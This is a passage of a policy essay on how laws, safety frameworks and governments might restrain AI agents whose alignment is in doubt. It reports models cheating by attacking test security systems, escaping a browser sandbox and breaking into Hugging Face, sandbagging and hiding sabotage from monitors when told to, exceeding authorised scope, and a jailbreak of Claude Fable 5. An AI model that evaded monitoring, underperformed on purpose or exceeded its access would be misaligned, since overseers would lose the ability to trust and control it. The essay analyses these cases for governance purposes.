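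Tan proposes a penalty of this type. A developer would place capital with an independent custodian before deployment, and would forfeit that capital if it deployed the agent without an independent safety certificate, even if the agent turned out to be safe. Tan's equation understates the deterrent because it multiplies the forfeited capital by the probability of misalignment, as if the developer lost the money only when the agent was misaligned. He accepts that a developer might still choose to forfeit the capital if it expected winning the race to bring total strategic dominance.

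The case for waiting until harm occurs is that officials may not know beforehand which acts are dangerous. Shavell argues that the less the state knows compared with the people it regulates, the more attractive later intervention becomes, because harm is evidence of danger. He favours acting earlier where the state knows more than they do, because someone who doesn't know that an insecticide causes cancer, for example, won't respond much to the threat of a penalty for the cancers. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors in choosing between liability and regulation: this difference in knowledge, whether injurers can pay in full, the chance that nobody sues, and administrative costs.

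The developer of an agent of doubtful alignment usually knows more than any official about how the agent works. Its estimate of *p* still isn't necessarily reliable, because it has $3 billion at stake and, if the agent is hiding its objectives, nobody knows what they are. A rule modelled on drug approval partly avoids the problem, but officials must still be able to judge the developer's evidence.

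Prohibitions also stop harmless agents. If the true probability of misalignment is 2%, a ban on 50 such agents stops 49 aligned agents along with one misaligned one, at a total cost of $150 billion in lost gains. Assuming society's gain equals the developer's, the ban is worth it if the misaligned agent would do more than $150 billion of damage. The ban would easily be justified if that agent did the $1 trillion of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, but not if it defrauded some customers before somebody switched it off.

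### Several developers deciding separately

The analysis so far has assumed one developer. Suppose instead that several developers could each deploy an agent of doubtful alignment, and that each independently has a 90% chance of refraining. With five developers, the chance that at least one deploys is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 20, it is 88%. To keep that chance at 10% with 20 developers, each would need about a 99.5% chance of refraining.

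The developers also disagree about *p*. If four put it at 2% and one puts it at 0.2%, a penalty of $200 billion stops the four but not the fifth. A penalty that looks adequate for the average developer may therefore not prevent deployment, because the most confident developer may still deploy.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a harmful action can go ahead even if no one is greedy or reckless. In its model, several people can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each estimates the action's value with a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. Each acts if their estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, the action still goes ahead when at least one estimate is positive, which becomes more likely as more people make estimates.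 The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

If an action's harm equals one standard deviation of the error in people's estimates, and the errors follow a bell curve, a single person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 97% with 20. Carlsmith briefly compares this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth.

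One historical example from Bostrom and colleagues resembles the saviour premium. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat saw that uranium could produce an enormous explosion and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's own project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

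Developers can partly avoid the curse by sharing evidence. If all five in the earlier example relied on the same test results and drew the same conclusions, they would all deploy or all refrain, and the chance of any deployment would fall from 41% to 10%. But if the shared test was misleading, all five would deploy. People also often still disagree when they have the same facts.

A developer can instead correct for the curse on its own, much as bidders in auctions bid less than their own estimate. It should ask what its agent is likely to be worth given that everybody else in its position has judged deployment a bad idea. In one version of the model, a lone decision-maker should act on any positive estimate, but each of four should act only if the estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating the curse as a flaw that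 afflicts any group of decision-makers, however they reason. That is right about careful reasoners, but a developer may find it easy to attribute a rival's restraint to something else, such as a less capable agent.

Common rules remove the need to rely on each developer's humility. If one regulator decides for all 20 developers and wrongly permits deployment 10% of the time, the chance of a mistake is 10%, compared with an 88% chance that at least one developer would wrongly deploy if each decided independently with the same error rate. A majority vote helps in a similar way, because the result depends on the middle estimate of deployment's value rather than the highest. National law has this effect only within one country. Bostrom and colleagues note that when countries decide separately, the one with the most favourable view is the most likely to permit the action, so the unilateralist's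 curse reappears among governments.

A group can also block too many good actions, because if every member has a veto, the most pessimistic member decides. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a broader objection, citing the original paper's concession that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues reply that other pressures may have made people too conformist in the past, and that the successes may be easier to remember than the failures. The objection is strongest for actions that people can undo. A company that wrongly withholds a safe agent can deploy it later, but it may be impossible to recall a misaligned agent that has copied itself onto other people's computers.

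### Preventing a deployment or delaying it

Most restraints may only delay an agent's deployment, because legislatures repeal laws, courts overturn them and companies rewrite their policies. If a restraint has a 5% chance of failing each month, it has a 54% chance of surviving one year, 29% of surviving two and about 5% of surviving five. For a 90% chance of lasting two years, the monthly risk of failure would have to be below about 0.44%. These figures assume a constant monthly risk, but an established agency may become harder to abolish, and the pressure to deploy agents will grow as they become more useful.

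Delaying deployment is enough if somebody can resolve the doubt before the restraint fails. If the agent proves safe, lifting the restraint does no harm. If it proves misaligned, the evidence raises *p*, and ordinary penalties begin to deter deployment. A developer that gives misalignment a 50% probability will wait if the penalty exceeds about $6 billion, compared with $150 billion before. A much weaker restraint could therefore replace a temporary ban, at least for developers that accept the evidence.

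How much time this takes depends on how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody knows. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the problem using judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In his scenario, going from a system that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at almost all cognitive tasks would take 18 months at full speed. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so development can take at most 30 months. Without new safety knowledge, the final system's risk would be about 57 times the limit, which is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe per month.

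The risk must be halved nearly six times to reach that limit. If the developer devotes all its computing power to safety research, this takes about 17 months, which fits within the 30 months. If the research is half as productive, it takes about 34 months, which is too long even if the developer uses no computing power to build the system. These values are assumed for the scenario rather than measured, but they show that whether a delay is long enough can depend on how productive the safety research is.

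The effect of a pause also depends on how developers use the time. Gan distinguishes a pause in which they move computing power from capability research to safety research from one in which they use all of it to serve customers. The second kind produces no new safety knowledge, so doubts about alignment will be just as serious when it ends. A pause on building stronger systems also leaves existing ones in use. If those carry a 1% risk of catastrophe each month, the risk over a two-year pause is about 21%.

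A developer that pauses alone has a shorter deadline. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another model of a pause, a follower overtakes the leader after about 12 months. That result mostly follows from the model's assumption that the follower takes 12 months to catch up.

The seven-month pause on recombinant DNA research gave scientists time to agree on precautions that made the research acceptable while doubts about it remained. Delay might work the same way for AI if developers could contain a doubtful agent well enough to use it safely without knowing its objectives. Without such containment or a reliable way to check the agent's objectives, a restraint has to last as long as the agent remains dangerous, and the same doubts will return with each more capable agent.

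## Capability thresholds and alignment doubts as triggers for safety rules

If the same doubts return with each more capable agent, governments and developers need a standing rule about which agents to hold back, with a trigger that somebody can observe. Existing laws and company policies use three kinds of trigger. Some are based on size, meaning the computing power used to train a model or the revenue of the company that trained it. Others are based on capability, such as the ability to break into well-protected computers. A few are based on evidence about alignment, such as signs that a model deceives its overseers or exceeds its instructions, and only these bear directly on whether an agent's alignment is in doubt.

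### Size and harm in the laws

Laws tend to start with the amount of computation used to train a model, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as carrying systemic risk on other grounds.

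California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOPs. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures after amendments brought it close to California's law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, SB 315. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims.

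These figures determine which companies have duties, but not which agents are too dangerous to use. For that, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. (Carlsmith's fourth premise requires a thousand times as much damage.) The incident must also have one of several listed causes, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks, and the framework must deal with models that get around oversight inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for SB 53 and the EU's law, accordingly covers some internal deployments where the risk comes from "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

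Under SB 53, a developer must also tell the state, normally within 15 days, if a model deceives the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring and thereby shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The rule exempts deception in tests designed to provoke it. This saves the state from receiving many reports about routine testing, but it also excludes much of the evidence that developers are likely to have before deployment. A developer that has to report may still keep the model in use.

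The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must assess four risks in every covered model: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Besides abilities, the code lists tendencies to consider, including deception, power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems. A signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Of the rules described here, this comes closest to making doubt about alignment a reason not to deploy, although the developer sets the standard for acceptable risk and is the first to judge whether the model meets it.

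### What the developers measure

The frontier developers' own safety frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds.

| Framework | Dangers it measures | Where misalignment comes in | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Models with certain dangerous abilities need safeguards against misaligned actions | At the "High" level, safeguards before release; at "Critical", during development too |
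| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (as rewritten in February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, automated research | "High-stakes sabotage" by AI that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive access | A published report on the risks and how the company limits them |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research | Reasoning good enough that the model might undermine human control | Automated monitoring of the model's reasoning |

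In all three, capability largely determines when the developer has to ask about alignment. This order makes sense because an agent that can't break into protected systems can't do the damage that such break-ins cause, whatever its objectives. A capability threshold therefore limits the possible harm even if people disagree about the probability of misalignment, and it covers both human criminals and misaligned agents. Capability is also easier to test than alignment, because an attack on a computer either works or fails. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's request for mandatory federal rules and asked for them to be "capability-based".

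Two agents with the same hacking score can behave very differently when nobody is watching. An agent can also do harm below the highest threshold. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face, as High rather than Critical. And an agent that deliberately performs badly on a capability test may stay below the threshold.

A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, concerned the relationship between capability thresholds and doubts about alignment. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release breached SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The group argued that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment at that level and that the company had not put them in place.

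OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently on long tasks. It judged from indirect tests that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and said it was confident that it had complied. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, which left the allegation unproven. The two sides disagreed about whether the model was capable enough for misalignment to matter, and neither side's case depended on whether it was misaligned. OpenAI had written the rule, chosen the tests and interpreted both.

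### GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" Critical cyber capability, its highest level, in Astra, a model still in development. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks for them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

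Because OpenAI could not rule this out, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites Astra and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training. The company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*.

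Further tests removed most of the uncertainty about capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, testers built another benchmark from 20 that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws in the process. In another test it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

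Two days later OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra. The Preparedness Framework allows a model rated Critical to be released with stronger safeguards, and OpenAI had concluded that Astra's reduced the risk of severe harm sufficiently. The general version refuses many requests for help with hacking, and OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. The trigger therefore delayed the model, made OpenAI test it more thoroughly and restricted some of its features.

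OpenAI said these safeguards had to cover both misuse and misalignment, and some of the evidence on misalignment was encouraging. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and gave the models a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often in Astra as in its predecessor.

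The same document reports that Astra is harder to monitor. Developers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of bad intentions. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to underperform without getting caught, it succeeded, and it could sometimes hide sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI points out that these results came mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. They don't show that Astra is inclined to deceive anyone. But they make its good results less informative, because a model that can hide bad behaviour would produce similar results.

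OpenAI paused some work because it could not rule out a dangerous capability, but the weaker evidence about alignment did not lead it to withhold the model. Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no developer had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

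Evidence about alignment can stop a deployment. OpenAI decided on its own to introduce an alignment test that models must pass before internal use, and later to shelve a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

### What a failed or passed test means

A rule that acts on alignment evidence has to specify how much doubt is too much. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of agents are misaligned. A test catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 agents the results would be:

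| Test result | Misaligned agents | Sound agents | Probability of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 29.6% |
| Passed | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |

Most flagged agents are sound because sound agents are much more common than misaligned ones. If a regulator could block only agents more likely than not to be misaligned, it would have to let all 1,000 through.

Whether a 30% chance of misalignment for a flagged agent, or 1.2% for one that passed, is low enough to allow deployment depends on how much damage a misaligned agent could do. Suppose society gains as much from deployment as the developer does, which is $3 billion in the previous section's example. Blocking a flagged agent is then worthwhile if misalignment would cost more than about $10 billion, and blocking one that passed is worthwhile if it would cost more than about $260 billion. If misalignment would cost $1 trillion,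 the expected damage from an agent that passed is about $12 billion, four times the gain. For catastrophes on Carlsmith's scale, the chance that a passing agent is misaligned therefore matters most, and this test isn't good enough to justify deploying agents that pass it.

A better test could justify deployment. It would have to catch about 95% of misaligned agents, instead of 80%, to lower the probability that an agent that passes is misaligned to 0.3%. At that probability, the expected loss from a $1 trillion catastrophe equals the $3 billion gain. Alternatively, the developer could require agents to pass a second test with the same error rates as the first. If the errors of the two tests were independent, only 0.26% of the agents that passed both would be misaligned, but about 19% of sound agents would fail at least one.

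That independence is hard to get, since an agent that recognises one test may well recognise the other. If misaligned agents learned to behave well enough during the test that it flagged only 10% of them, the same rate as for sound agents, the probability that a passing agent was misaligned would remain at 5%. Retraining every flagged agent until it passes can have the same effect, because it may only teach misaligned agents to hide, as Soares fears. All 50 of them would then eventually pass.

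Nobody knows the true share of misaligned agents either. If it were 20% instead of 5%, an agent that passed the same test would have a 5.3% chance of being misaligned, and a flagged agent would have a 67% chance. People who disagree about how common misalignment is will therefore disagree about what a test result implies, even if they accept the test's error rates.

### Who has to prove what

With so much uncertainty, the result will often depend on who bears the burden of proof, which bills before the US Congress allocate differently. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, a bill that Anthropic has promoted would let the government block a release only if the model posed a risk of harming more than 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the developer losing control. The burden would fall on the government, because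 the Commerce Department would have to take its evidence to a federal judge. Since the bill refers to risk, the judge might not need to find that an agent was probably misaligned, but the department would still need evidence of danger, not just a lack of evidence of safety.

The Frontier Act, introduced in July 2026, has a stricter trigger. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The word "imminent" suits a cyberattack in progress better than an agent that behaves well now but may seek power in three years.

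A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put more of the burden on developers. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), developers of advanced AI would submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment, and the department would study dangers including loss of control. Senator Chris Van Hollen applied a similar principle to OpenAI's Astra. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes his demand that OpenAI remove the model from public use if the company "cannot guarantee safety" and monitor the model effectively.

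The argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they hold most of the evidence, can produce more, and gain from deployment. If missing evidence counts against release, they also have a reason to fund better tests, whereas a rule that restricts release only after danger is proven gives them a reason not to look for it. The main argument against it is that tests can't guarantee practical PS-alignment, so Van Hollen's standard, taken literally, would ban every capable agent, including the harmless majority. A workable rule must state how much risk is acceptable, and it can exempt weak agents by placing the burden on developers only above a capability threshold.

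Safety cases are one way to do this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. The developer has to explain why its evidence supports the conclusion, and a reviewer can challenge each step. Besides showing that the agent in the example passed the test, the developer would have to defend the 80% catch rate and explain why the agent couldn't recognise the test.

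A developer could make a safety case without settling whether the agent is aligned, by arguing either that the agent lacks the ability to do serious harm or that monitoring and restricted access would contain it even if it tried. Both arguments get harder to make as agents become more capable, and Astra's results on monitoring already weaken the second.

### Proposals that start from the doubt

Michael Cohen and four colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that testing will never settle whether the most capable agents are safe. They consider long-term planning agents, which choose plans by how well they expect them to serve a goal over a long period. If the goal is to collect reward and people might withhold it, a sufficiently capable agent has an incentive to take control from those people and to hide that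 aim during a test. A test would reveal little unless it gave the agent a real opportunity to take control, which would be dangerous.

They conclude that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should tightly control the resources needed to build them. The ban would depend on an agent's design and expected capability, so a good test result would not lift it. This conclusion follows directly if they are right about the incentive. If many such agents would in fact be harmless, the ban would give up all their benefits and leave no safe way to build one and find out whether it is harmless. Regulators would also have to decide which agents count. Many current agents are language models trained partly on long tasks, and people can reasonably disagree about whether they pursue a long-term goal at all.

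In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a limit that could move. Pachocki's proposal, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, uses a measure of how well a model predicts text. During the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Perplexity is low if the model gives a high probability to the tokens that actually come next. For a text of *N* tokens, its logarithm is

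log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(next token, given the tokens before it)

OpenAI calculates this on text it kept out of training, mainly its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 37%. A later model that scored about 0.76 (47%) began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 (about 50%), but doesn't know what they will be.

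Pachocki uses perplexity because of this uncertainty. A capability threshold works only for dangers somebody has thought to test for, while perplexity might indicate that a model is likely to have new abilities before anyone can name them. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and commit not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought. Developers would also agree on how to test the safety cases for such models by the time anybody first uses them.

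In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how far AI can surpass people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, focusing at the first on whether people can monitor the model. A capability measure would still trigger the restraint, but lifting it would depend on evidence about monitoring. A limit on training would also apply before a model was deployed internally, a stage that a rule about public release would miss.

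Pachocki lists four problems with perplexity as a measure of capability. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out gains from later stages of development, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. And no one knows the lowest possible score, so as models approach it, small improvements in the score may hide large improvements in ability.

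The omission of later training is probably the most serious of these. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though the models had become much more useful. A limit just below GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all of that progress. He still thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure among several, and OpenAI proposes using it alongside other evaluations.

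There is also no limit to enforce yet. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. It also reports an objection from Microsoft's AI chief that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation on the same day as Altman and Brockman. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that it includes safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models further, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. The length of a delay under the thresholds would depend on evidence, while the waiting period would end on schedule even if the doubts were unresolved.

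## Government powers to block or withdraw an AI system

A capability threshold or waiting period can hold back an AI agent only if someone has the legal power to enforce it. Several governments can now demand information from frontier developers, but few have laws written to let them stop a frontier model.

Legal powers over AI can be ranked roughly by how directly they can stop a deployment. The mildest is disclosure, which requires a developer to publish how it manages risks. Duties to report incidents go a little further, followed by outside audits and compulsory tests of the model. Fines punish a developer that breaks any of these rules. Restriction or recall takes a system off the market, and prior approval keeps it off until an official agrees to its release. The milder powers still matter, because an official who can order a recall may first learn of the danger from an audit or an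 incident report.

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Reports | Outside checks | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Risk documents, serious incidents | The Commission can evaluate a model itself | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California (SB 53) | Safety framework, incidents | None compulsory | None |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Safety framework, incidents | None compulsory | None |
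| Illinois (SB 315) | Safety framework, incidents | Audits from 2028 | None |
| US federal government | No general duty | Tests, mostly by agreement | None written for AI, but officials used export controls in 2026 |
| United Kingdom | No general duty | Tests by agreement | None written for frontier AI |
| China | Registration of algorithms | Security assessment before launch | Prior approval in effect, for services offered to the public |

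### What the laws in force allow

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can examine the model directly. Under Article 93 it can then request that the developer correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

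The Commission can use these powers before anyone has been harmed. It can demand measures against a systemic risk once its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", and poor results on alignment tests could raise one. Of the laws now in force in the West, this is the most promising for stopping an agent of doubtful alignment. But the recall power applies to models on the market, and Article 93 doesn't mention a developer's use of a model for its own work.

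The fine may also be too small to deter some companies. A developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion would risk at most $1.5 billion, half of the $3 billion it gained by not waiting in the earlier example. If it weighed only the fine against that gain, it would keep selling and pay. But if it openly refused to comply, it would presumably also lose European customers and face further proceedings.

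California's SB 53 has much weaker penalties, at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The law exists mainly to produce evidence. Ziosi and her co-authors describe it as a response to a dilemma in which acting early may entrench bad policy but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks, and they say it should not be treated as final. Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with outside bodies that check or audit AI systems. On 18 November the state also published recommendations for further legislation. Varona (2026) summarises these as safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

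The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and left duties to publish and report, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The ban would have suited agents of doubtful alignment well, because it applied to risk and did not require an injury, although the developer would have been the first to judge whether a risk was unreasonable.

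Britain has no law on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers and can't block a release. China requires a security assessment and registration before a company launches a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which in practice works as prior approval. Officials can also suspend a service that breaks the rules. However, they focus heavily on what a model says about politics, and the rules exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. A developer could therefore use an agent of doubtful alignment internally without going through the process.

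### Questions, investigations and bans

The Commission has begun with its mildest power. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had published such findings about Astra. This question is the closest that enforcement has come so far to Carlsmith's concerns about alignment.

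In an open letter, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called on the Commission to go on to use its stronger powers, up to removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

Some incidents may never be reported to the Commission. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but defines these by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent's escape from a test may not count if it hurts nobody. LawAI, a research organisation that studies AI law, says in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a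 public library of code packages. The company also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Medicare breach. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason, and wants regulators to interpret the duty according to its purpose.

An official at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Such an investigation can lead to an order, but it doesn't stop a product in the meantime.

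Governments have taken AI products offline for reasons other than alignment. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, saying that the company had no legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and controls. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Both lifted their blocks within weeks, after promises of better safeguards. The authorities could act quickly because they already had powers over personal data or online content and could point to people whose rights the product had violated. They would have neither advantage in trying to block an agent because it might misbehave in the future.

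### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The widest shutdown so far affected an American model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected users, but more safeguards against misuse. The next day, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had called for compulsory tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research. President Trump's executive order on AI did not require such tests.

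Two days after that report, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, ordered Amodei's company, Anthropic, to cut off every foreign national's access to two of its models, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everybody, and did so.

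The reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that researchers at Amazon used Fable 5 to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new frontier releases. No outside body examined the evidence in public, so it is hard to say who was right about the danger.

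On 26 June, Fortune (2026) reports, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. The department withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts the length of the restrictions at 18 days. Anthropic had added safeguards that passed some cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. It also promised to give federal testers access to future models before release.

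When the dispute ended, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the word "alignment" to mean alignment with American interests (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The officials worried about hostile people misusing the model, and none of these accounts suggests that they suspected it of having objectives of its own. Nobody has reported a government blocking an agent because of doubts about its alignment in Carlsmith's sense.

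The episode is still good evidence that a government can respond quickly. Officials acted three days after the release, without going to court, and a company with hundreds of millions of users complied the same day. This counts against the view that no government would dare to withdraw a popular and profitable model.

The order is weaker evidence that export controls would work again. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls, and advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar order and still serve Americans. It could also keep using the agent internally, as long as no foreign employee had access.

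The US government intervened in at least one other release that summer. According to DW, officials asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at first, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* says the government mandated this limited preview. OpenAI released the models more widely in July.

### Whom the American proposals would let stop an agent

Members of Congress and AI companies have proposed several ways to give such decisions a firmer basis. To compare them, suppose an agent can do weeks of office and research work. In testing it usually behaved well, but in a few simulated tasks it sabotaged the work and hid this from its monitors. Its developer can't tell whether it would do the same in real use, and so far it has harmed nobody.

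| Proposal | Who could block it | On what showing | How fast | Would it stop this agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | At once | Perhaps, for a few months |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage | When the judge rules | Probably not |
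| Amodei's five principles | The government | Capabilities over a limit without matching safeguards | Before training or use | Perhaps, depending on the limit |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress, through the law itself | No finding about the particular agent | When the law takes effect | Only if it counts as superintelligent or is still in development |

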